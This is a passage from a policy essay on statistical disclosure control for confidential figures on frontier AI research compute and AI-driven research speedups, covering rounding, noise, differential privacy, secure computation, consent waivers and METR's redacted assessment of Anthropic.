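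Estimates of speedups often have a wide range even before anyone tries to hide them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the historical rate of progress, could plausibly be anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimated gain over the historical rate is therefore 1.0, with a range of 0.3 to 2.0. A rival that obtains such an estimate learns less than it would if the single number were exact, and publishing a band narrower than this range would mainly hide differences that nobody can measure reliably.

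### Publishing growth instead of levels

A publisher can also withhold the total and report only its growth. If the total rises from 1,000 to 1,200 units, the publisher reports that research compute grew by 20 percent, or that an index rose from 100 to 120. B then has no total from which to subtract its own 300.

This protection fails if B can work out the size of the increase. Suppose B adds up the industry's new data centres and estimates that the five developers together gained 200 units for research. Since 200 units are 20 percent of the first year's total, that total must have been 1,000. If B's estimate is uncertain by 10 percent, B can place the total between 900 and 1,100, which is what it would have learned if the publisher had printed that range. If the total for any one year leaks, B can also convert every other year of the index into units.

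A developer's growth rate can itself be sensitive. In the invented second year, A's compute rose from 400 to 550, or 37.5 percent. B could estimate that increase from the two totals, or equally well from the total's growth rate if it knows each developer's share of the first total. If B again guesses that C, D and E grew by between 5 and 15 percent, it can work out that A's compute grew by between 34 and 41 percent.

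B's estimate gets worse if B is less sure of the shares. If B knows its own share but knows only that A's is between 35 and 45 percent, the range for A's growth widens to between 32 and 46 percent. The publisher can also widen the range by rounding. If it rounds growth to the nearest 10 percentage points, B can tell only that A grew by between 21 and 54 percent, even if B knows the shares exactly.

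If the publisher releases an index and omits the level, readers can still judge fairly well whether the race for computing power is speeding up, but they cannot compare research compute with a country's electricity supply or with what one large training run needs.

### Delay

Delaying the release of figures, as the 45-day and 90-day limits in the Agri Stats settlement do, relies on the figures going out of date. Figures about frontier AI lose their value quickly, and at the same rate for rivals as for everyone else.

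Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The table compares that pace with computing capacity quadrupling every year, OpenAI's estimated pace.

| Delay | Growth in time horizons during the delay | Growth in capacity during the delay |
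|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4 times |

If the total is published a year late, B can still use subtraction to place A's old figure between 370 and 430 units. To estimate A's current figure, B must also guess how much A has grown. If B thinks that A's compute has at least doubled and at most quadrupled, the range becomes 740 to 1,720 units, which is probably too wide for B to use in planning. If A has told its investors that its compute tripled, B can triple the old range and get an estimate that is proportionally as precise as the old one.

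Less precise speedup figures now are usually more useful than fully precise ones next year, because a government would want them mainly as an early warning. A report that arrives six months late describes research done with models that could handle tasks only about a third as long as current models can, though being able to do longer tasks does not necessarily make a laboratory faster in proportion. A year's delay is easier to accept for figures on research compute, which historians and economists can still use.

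### Random noise on each firm's figure

In *Using Noise for Disclosure Limitation of Establishment Tabular Data*, Evans, Zayatz and Slanta (1998) of the US Census Bureau proposed changing each firm's figure before adding up the total. The Bureau has since used the method. The agency multiplies each firm's figure by a random factor close to either 1.1 or 0.9. Factors above and below 1 are equally likely, so the noise does not push totals up or down on average. The agency keeps the noise percentage and every firm's factor secret.

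Suppose the factors for A to E are 1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1:

| Developer | True figure | Factor | Altered figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1.1 | 440 |
| B | 300 | 0.9 | 270 |
| C | 150 | 1.1 | 165 |
| D | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| E | 50 | 1.1 | 55 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,020 |

The published total is 2 percent too high. B reported 300 but doesn't know whether the agency added 270 or 330 to the total for it. Even if B knows the true combined figure for C, D and E to within 10 percent, and knows that every factor is exactly 1.1 or 0.9, the possible figures for A range from 297 to 563. The noisy total therefore passes the 15 percent margin.

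The small error in the total was partly luck. A and B supply 70 percent of the total, so its error depends mainly on their two factors. The total is off by at most 4 percent when those factors go in opposite directions, as here, and by 4 to 10 percent when they go in the same direction, which happens half the time. A national total would include thousands of firms, whose errors would mostly cancel out.

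When a company has several subsidiaries, the agency should alter all their figures in the same direction so that the changes don't offset each other. If A reported 250 and 150 units on separate forms and the agency multiplied the first by 1.1 and the second by 0.9, the altered figures would add up to 410, only 2.5 percent above the true total of 400. Evans and colleagues therefore give all the parts of a company factors that are either all above 1 or all below 1.

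They tested the method on a survey of American companies' research and development spending, using a table that split federal from company funding for 26 industry groups. They drew the random factors 1,000 times. The 11 cells that suppression would have blanked as unsafe changed by 11.1 percent on average. Suppression would also have blanked 12 safe cells, only to protect those 11. These changed by 2.8 percent on average, so readers could have had those 12 figures with little error. However, one of the 11 unsafe cells typically changed by less than 7 percent.

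Evans and colleagues would still print a warning flag in place of any cell that was unsafe or had changed a lot. If an AI report had only one total, replacing it with a flag would amount to suppression, so the publisher would have to print the noisy figure and explain the noise. Evans and colleagues also expected that some firms might resent preparing careful answers that an agency then alters. Webb and colleagues cite a later evaluation which found that the method protects small cells too little and distorts large totals too much.

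Publishing more than one total weakens the protection. *A layered perturbation method for the protection of tabular outputs*, from Statistics Canada, warns that readers may recover a single firm's altered figure by subtracting one total from another. If a publisher released noisy totals with and without E, the difference would be 1,020 − 965 = 55. A reader who knew that the factor was 1.1 or 0.9 would conclude that E has either 50 or 61 units. Each firm's figure therefore needs enough noise to protect it on its own, and a publisher with a 15 percent margin should use factors of at most 0.85 or at least 1.15.

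The publisher must also decide whether to keep the same factors every year. Evans and colleagues left the effect on trends for later research. If the five factors stay fixed, the second year's true total of 1,200 becomes 1,234, and the published growth is 21 percent instead of 20. If every factor switches to the other side of 1, the second total is 1,166 and growth appears to be 14 percent. Fixed factors preserve trends better and stop an intruder from averaging out the noise over several years.

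For speedups, the noise factor should multiply only the gain, which is the amount above 1. Multiplying E's whole speedup of 1.1 by 0.9 would give 0.99, which would imply that AI had slowed E's research. Applying the table's five factors to the gains changes the mean speedup from 1.54 to 1.55.

### Differential privacy

All the tests so far depend on what the publisher assumes an intruder knows. Differential privacy removes that assumption. It requires the publisher to add enough random noise that the result would be almost as likely if any one firm's figure had been completely different.

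Call the randomised calculation M, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in one firm's figure. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one set of data as under the other. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) explains this guarantee as a limit on how much any attacker's beliefs can change. Suppose B already knows every figure except A's and thinks A is equally likely to have 300 or 400 units. After seeing the published result, B can be at most 73 percent sure of either.

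The usual way to achieve differential privacy for a total is to add Laplace noise, which is most likely to be near zero but is sometimes very large. Its scale is the most that one firm could change the total by, divided by ε. The publisher must therefore cap each firm's contribution, and must choose the cap without looking at the data. With a cap of 600 units and ε = 1, the scale is 600 and the standard deviation is 600 × √2, or about 850 units.

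Noise that large makes a total of 1,000 units useless. The published figure would be off by more than 416 units half the time and below zero about 9 percent of the time. So much noise is needed because there are few firms, and it has to hide whether a single developer has no compute or 600 units, which is more than half of the total.

Adding noise to a mean speedup works no better. If the publisher limits each speedup to between 1 and 4, one developer can change the mean of five by at most 3/5 = 0.6. The standard deviation of the noise is then 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, which is larger than the true mean gain of 0.54. The published mean would have a one-in-five chance of falling below 1.0, which would wrongly suggest that AI slows research. With the same limits, the publisher would need about 85 developers to reduce the standard deviation to 0.05.

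It could instead choose a larger ε. Reducing the noise on the compute total to 50 units takes an ε of about 17, which provides almost no guarantee because one result could be 24 million times as likely under one set of data as under another. Annual reports weaken the guarantee further because their ε values add up. Four reports with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 4, which allows a ratio of up to 55.

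Lowering the cap reduces the noise but makes the total too low. With a cap of 200, the publisher would count A and B as 200 units each, and the total would be 700 before any noise. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and Pujol, 2023) describes the same problem for four retail businesses with 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 employees. A cap high enough for the largest business requires enough noise to obscure the total, while a low cap leaves out most of the jobs.

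### What formal methods for business data give up

Researchers have responded by weakening the guarantee for large firms. Seeman and colleagues let the permitted privacy loss grow with a firm's size, using a formula that the publisher makes public. In their example, a business with 150 employees is allowed three times as much loss as one with 50. The same formula with steps of 50 units would allow A eight times as much loss as E. In an industry where rivals most want the largest developer's figure, that figure would get the weakest protection.

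Webb and colleagues object that policymakers will find it hard to defend giving some firms weaker guarantees than others. They instead give up hiding whether a large business is in the data or roughly how big it is, since everyone already knows that the business exists. They only try to stop readers from learning its figure too precisely. The publisher draws an interval around each firm's figure and adds enough noise to make values within that interval hard to tell apart.

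They recommend setting the intervals on the square roots of the figures. In their example, a business with 3 employees gets an interval from 1.5 to 5, and one with 36,000 gets an interval from about 35,810 to 36,190. This gives small firms more protection in percentage terms and large firms more in absolute terms.

This method works much better for the five developers. The publisher could allow each square root to vary by 1.5, which gives A an interval from 342 to 462 units and E one from 31 to 73. To publish the total, it would:

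1. take the square root of 1,000, which is about 31.6;
2. add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5;
3. square the result and subtract 2.25, which corrects a small upward bias.

The published total would have a standard deviation of about 95 units, or 9.5 percent, compared with 850 units for ordinary differential privacy. An intruder who already knew the other four figures exactly would still estimate A's figure with a typical error of 95 units, or 24 percent. Suppose this intruder tests whether A has 462 units rather than 400, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If A does have 462, the test will detect it at most 26 percent of the time.

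The guarantee is much weaker for values further apart. At the same false-alarm risk, an intruder could distinguish 400 units from 256 up to 91 percent of the time. A developer that wants to hide even its approximate size would not accept this, but outsiders already publish estimates of approximate size.

Webb and colleagues tested their methods on confidential employment data from one US state. The results were within 3 percent of the true figures for all but the smallest groups of businesses. On synthetic data, ordinary noise that protected every business equally made the results "fairly useless". The groups often contained hundreds or thousands of businesses, so a total for five developers would be less accurate.

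Their case for square roots also fits AI less well. They assume that outsiders know large businesses more precisely, in percentage terms, than small ones. Disneyland Resort, for example, publishes a rounded figure of 36,000 employees. In frontier AI, the best-documented developer, SpaceXAI, is the smallest. An AI publisher should therefore choose the intervals based on how closely a rival may estimate the largest developer's figure, then check that they also protect the smallest developers enough.

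This noise gives the same guarantee of protection wherever the true total falls, whereas a band protects poorly when the total lies near its edge. The publisher can also disclose exactly how it generates the noise, which the Census Bureau's method does not allow. However, readers can be sure that a band contains the true total, while a noisy total is occasionally off by 20 percent.

### Secure multi-party computation

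The protections described so far assume that someone collects all the developers' figures and keeps them safe. Secure multi-party computation removes the need for that person, because it lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without any of them showing their own data to anyone else.

In a simple version, each developer splits its figure into five random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. A might split 400 into 950, −720, 310, −200 and 60. No single piece reveals anything about A's figure. Each developer then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The five sums add up to the total, 1,000, and no developer has seen another's figure.

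The Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a system of this kind for cyberattacks, called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement). Companies had been reluctant to report their losses to a third party that hackers might breach. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large companies with average revenues of $24 billion contributed data on 50 security incidents. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that each company encrypted its data before sending it, and that a central server did the calculations without being able to read the data. Unlocking the result required a separate key from every company.

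SCRAM showed which security failures had cost the companies the most, including three with total losses above $1 million each. Other firms had wanted to see the first results before contributing their own data, so a successful trial may help recruit reluctant participants.

The encryption protects only the inputs. As *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) explains, participants in a secure computation learn nothing about each other's data except what they can infer from the output. For the five developers, the output is still 1,000, so B's subtraction works as before.

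*Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty's 2024 master's-level engineering thesis at MIT, used linear programming to show that SCRAM's published results revealed sensitive information about individual companies. SCRAM's creators had acknowledged that a larger sample would make a single incident's cost less likely to leak. They hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, far more than the number developing frontier AI.

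Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups and proposed two others. The first groups similar values into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each cluster, but with five developers, a cluster may contain only one or two firms. The second turns numbers into yes-or-no questions and has each company randomly change some of its answers. In a basic version of that technique, each of five developers might tell the truth three-quarters of the time and give the opposite answer otherwise. After correcting for the false answers, the publisher's estimate of how many of the five would truthfully say yes would typically be off by about two.

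Secure computation also makes mistakes harder to find. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* notes that one of SCRAM's companies had formatted its data wrongly. If E entered 50,000 chips instead of 50 units, the total would be 50,950, and nobody could look at the inputs to see why. The publisher also couldn't run the p% rule, because it can't see the figures. The developers could build the test into the calculation, so that the total appears only if it passes the test. But SCRAM could only count and add, and the test requires comparing figures. Because SCRAM needs every company's key, one developer that disliked the result could also block it.

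For a report on frontier AI, the main benefit is protection against theft. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the publisher's computers would find no returns to steal. The publisher would still have to round the total or add noise to it before anyone decrypted it.

### Matching protections to figures and intruders

The choices below assume a 15 percent margin and the five invented developers. A publisher would need to repeat the calculations with its own figures.

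| Figure | Intruder | Suitable protection | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | Outsider, or a rival that knows only its own figure | None needed | Nothing |
| Total research compute | Rival that knows the smaller developers' combined figure to within 10% | Rounding to the nearest 100, if the result passes | Up to 5% accuracy |
| Total research compute | Intruder that knows every other developer's figure | A band of 900 to 1,100, if the result passes, or noise on the square root | About 10% accuracy |
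| Compute by region or use | Rival that is one of the few contributors to a cell | Suppression of the whole breakdown | All detail below the total |
| Growth in total compute | Rival that knows the developers' shares | Rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points | Small changes in the rate of growth |
| Mean speedup | Rival that knows only its own speedup | Publishing the simple mean without other statistics | The spread between developers |
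| Number of developers that answered yes | Another participant | Vaguer wording, such as "at least one" | The exact number |
| Individual returns before publication | Thief, or the publisher's own staff | Secure computation, with a further protection for the result | Independent checks of the data |

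## Publishing when no aggregate is safe

Sometimes no version of a figure is both safe to publish and accurate enough to use. Suppose only A, B and E from the invented example report their research compute, at 400, 300 and 50 units, and officials need to know the total of 750 to within 5 percent. If B knows E's compute to within 10 percent, B can use even a total blurred by 5 percent to work out that A's compute is between 357.5 and 442.5 units, which is within 11 percent of the true figure. A publisher that wants to keep firms from estimating each other's compute to within 15 percent therefore cannot release the total.

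The publisher then has three options. It can ask the firms at risk for permission, let an outside assessor publish a conclusion without the data, or show the figures only to officials and cleared reviewers.

### Asking the firms at risk

The US National Agricultural Statistics Service has a formal procedure for the first option. It can publish a crop or livestock estimate that would otherwise fail its rules if publication is in the industry's interest. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices* explains that all parties at risk must agree, that they may revoke their consent, and that the agreements come up for renewal every five years. The service does not accept these waivers for its Census of Agriculture.

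Two other agencies in the same survey also used waivers. The Economic Research Service needed written permission from any respondent that supplied 60 percent or more of a figure. The Bureau of Economic Analysis very rarely asked companies to waive confidentiality.

Which firms are at risk depends on what the publisher thinks their rivals know. If A and B know nothing about E, B's estimate of A is 450, which is 12.5 percent too high and fails a 15 percent rule. A's estimate of B is 350, which is 16.7 percent too high and passes, so the publisher needs permission only from A. If A and B each know E's compute to within 10 percent, each can estimate the other's compute to within 2 percent, and the publisher needs permission from both.

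A single refusal then blocks the total, and the publisher can't get around it by leaving out the firm that refused. If B refuses and the publisher releases a total of 450 for A and E alone, those two can calculate each other's figures exactly. B keeps its own figure private but still learns that A and E have 450 units between them, just as it would have by subtracting its own 300 from the full total of 750.

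Asking for consent can also disclose information. A firm can't give informed consent without knowing how exposed it is, but if the publisher tells A that B's estimate of A's figure would be 12.5 percent too high, A can multiply its own figure, 400, by 0.125 and get E's exact figure of 50. Even from a request sent only to A, A could infer that the total had failed. The publisher should therefore ask every contributor, before any data arrive, whether it would allow a total from which a rival could estimate its figure more closely than the chosen margin.

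Five years is also too long for an AI agreement. Computing capacity that quadruples every year grows about a thousandfold in five years, and a firm comfortable with disclosure today may be in a different position by then. Consent for one release at a time would suit this industry better. A firm that revoked its consent would stop later releases, but rivals would keep the totals they had already seen.

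### When one firm publishes its own figure

A developer can also publish its own figure without asking anyone. Suppose all five invented developers contribute to the total of 1,000, and A then announces that it has 400 units. Every reader can subtract 400, so the five-firm total becomes a four-firm total of 600. B is now the largest firm whose figure is still secret, and it has lost much of its protection:

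| Who estimates B's 300 units | Ceiling before A's announcement | Ceiling after it | Excess over B's true figure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 1,000 | 600 | 233%, then 100% |
| A | 600 | 600 | 100%, then 100% |
| C | 850 | 450 | 183%, then 50% |
| D | 900 | 500 | 200%, then 67% |
| E | 950 | 550 | 217%, then 83% |

A learns nothing new, since it already knew its own figure, and C gains the most. With a 15 percent margin, B's figure is now safe from C only if C's estimate of the combined figure for D and E could be off by at least 30 percent.

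If B then publishes its 300, the remaining three firms total 300 units, and D can work out that C has at most 200, which is 33 percent above C's actual figure. If C publishes too, D and E can calculate each other's figures exactly, although neither agreed to any of these disclosures.

The publisher cannot withdraw a total once it is out, so before each release it should ask contributors whether they plan to publish their own figures for the same date, and test the total as if any planned figures were already public. If every contributor is willing to be named, the publisher can print the individual figures.

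### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Firms that won't agree to publish their data may agree to show it to someone who publishes a conclusion. METR published such a conclusion about the speed of research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

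METR received broad access, including training metrics, training compute for each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model, according to its own list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

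METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, or plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast, though the team was not unanimous. The main public evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that, on benchmarks, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

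Readers can dispute that part of the case. For instance, METR suggested two reasons the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models: the benchmarks may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Readers can't argue with the rest in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, adds that the reasons for crediting most of the continuing acceleration to AI are also missing. So the public has METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, but not the argument for it.

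According to METR, Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors move faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this reason without endorsing it and told readers they had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

This drawback is more serious than it would be for a simple measurement. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different number. By contrast, METR stated in its earlier report on four companies that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

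Anthropic also limited which questions METR could answer. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. METR disclosed this but had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public learned nothing about the split. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It acknowledged, too, that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

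METR has still been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In an updated version of its review, METR stated that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic should have left non-public evidence out of the report.

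Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. In October, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff had access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Even without a veto, a company can weaken a report by deciding which evidence readers see.

### How much "less than two" can conceal

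METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an assessor can add to a company's own statement. In the report's public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported to investors that the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used one leading indicator in the private version to derive its figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to Chan and Huamani, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration,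 but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low.

The public wording was accurate as a summary of the central estimate, but it would have been just as accurate for a company with a speedup of 1.2. A reader who took "significantly faster" to mean 1.5 would have put the gain at 0.5, about half of the 0.97 implied by that indicator. The wording also hid how uncertain the answer was. If an estimate of 1.97 has a typical error of 0.2 in either direction, there is a 44 percent chance that the true value is above 2. (The error of 0.2 is invented.)

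A rival that already had reason to think Anthropic's speedup was at least 1.8 could have used the same sentence to place it between 1.8 and 2.0. A threshold statement can therefore give a competitor a close estimate even when the public learns very little from it.

Risk-level labels work the same way. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. A reader who compared only the ratings would have seen no change.

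A company can also cross a threshold without having measured anything above it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its share-sale filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Readers could not conclude from this that the company had measured a speedup of 2.

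An assessor can avoid most of these problems by giving an estimate with a range, as METR did when it gave an estimate of "about twice" and a range of 1.3 to 3. An assessor who can only say that a value is above or below a threshold should also say how likely it is that the true value is on the other side, and whether the statement refers to measurements or expectations.

### Showing the figures only to officials or cleared reviewers

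Statistical agencies let approved people see data that the agencies can't publish. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices* describes researchers reading company records at the Bureau of Economic Analysis after swearing the same confidentiality oath as its staff. The Census Bureau runs secure research centres with one of its employees on site, and checks that results don't reveal confidential data before they leave.

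A researcher in such a centre could see A's 400 units but couldn't publish the total of 750, because it would fail the same check. This option helps someone decide, for example, whether to require a safety measure, but the public must trust that they decided well.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as compute and training information, would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

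Officials could request information that evaluators cannot publish. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's report but accepts that without them there would be no report. He wants Congress to obtain the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Legislators would then not have to rely on METR's judgment, though they would need staff who could interpret the evidence.

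Every additional holder of the data is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses. A reviewer that holds several developers' figures is a more valuable target than any one of them, because a thief could take all the figures at once.

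### The case for publishing evidence and the case against

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. She writes about the risk of losing control of AI, but her argument also applies to speedups and, less directly, to compute.

She gives three reasons. First, developers need to know what the others are doing in enough detail to copy it and agree on common safety standards, and they learn this mainly from publications, because sharing information privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Second, scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress, so they would probably favour different trade-offs between safety and speed. Third, nobody can tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one from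 the verdict alone.

Cotra accepts that companies will redact intellectual property and that evaluators have limited time. When METR investigated the Hugging Face hack, for example, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, as Brinsa reports. The details could help foreign laboratories as well as American ones. A foreign government might also increase its spending if it learned that an American developer had doubled its pace, even without learning how.

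Cotra and McCandlish agree that competitors read what evaluators publish and act on it. Cotra wants competitors to copy each other's safety practices, and McCandlish doesn't want them to copy what makes research faster. They therefore disagree partly about whether an evaluator can publish information about safety practices without also revealing how to speed up research. This should often be possible if the evaluator publishes only a number. A rival could learn from a speedup of 2.0 that such a gain is achievable, and from a figure of 400 units how much compute it would have to match, but it couldn't learn from either number what to do with its machines. An estimate of how much one training technique contributed would come much closer to revealing that.

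Several facts would help to settle individual cases:

- Could a rival use the information? The publisher could show a redacted passage to former laboratory researchers, under a confidentiality agreement, and ask what they would do differently at a competitor. If they can't name anything, the case for the redaction is weak.
- Do rivals or foreign governments already have it? If they do, withholding it mainly keeps it from the public.
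- How soon will it go out of date? A compute figure loses most of its value within a year or so, but a training method may go on working. Redactions of figures could therefore expire on a fixed date.
- Would a second assessor reach the same conclusion? If two teams worked separately from the same confidential evidence and both arrived at about twice the old rate, readers would have less need to see it. If one found 1.3 and the other 3, they would have a strong reason to ask for more.
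- Would developers stop cooperating? Anthropic gave METR this access on the condition that it could redact non-public information. Nobody knows whether it would have accepted stricter terms, but a government that could compel disclosure would not have to find out.

The case for naming companies is weaker for research compute than for speedups. A reader who wants to know how fast the industry is growing needs only the total, and A's figure is useful mainly to A's competitors and investors. An average speedup may hide what matters most, because a single developer that pulls far ahead could be dangerous even if the other four have gained nothing.

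### A sequence of decisions

A publisher can work through the options in this order and stop at the first one that succeeds:

1. Group contributors by owner, set p and q before the data arrive, and test the exact figure together with all earlier releases and the firms' own public statements.
2. If it fails, test a version that is rounded, banded or noisy, using limits fixed in advance. Reject any version that is too vague for its purpose.
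3. If no useful version passes, check whether every firm at risk consented in advance. If so, publish the figure, unless a contributor's own announcement has put another firm at risk.
4. If any of those firms refused, ask an independent assessor to publish a conclusion. The assessor should state who could redact evidence, what kinds of evidence are missing and whether the conclusion depends on them.
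5. Test the conclusion as if it were a published figure. If it identifies a firm or lets a rival estimate one too closely, give the data only to officials or cleared reviewers, and announce which question they are examining.

The fifth step is necessary because an assessor can disclose a figure in words. Suppose B refuses to let the publisher print the total of 750. If the assessor writes that the three developers have more than 740 units, B can subtract its own 300 and at most 55 for E, and conclude that A has more than 385. That bound is less than 4 percent below A's true figure. If officials only need to know whether the three have more than 500 units, the assessor can safely answer yes, because B would learn only that A and E together have more than 200, which it could have guessed from knowing that A is larger than B.
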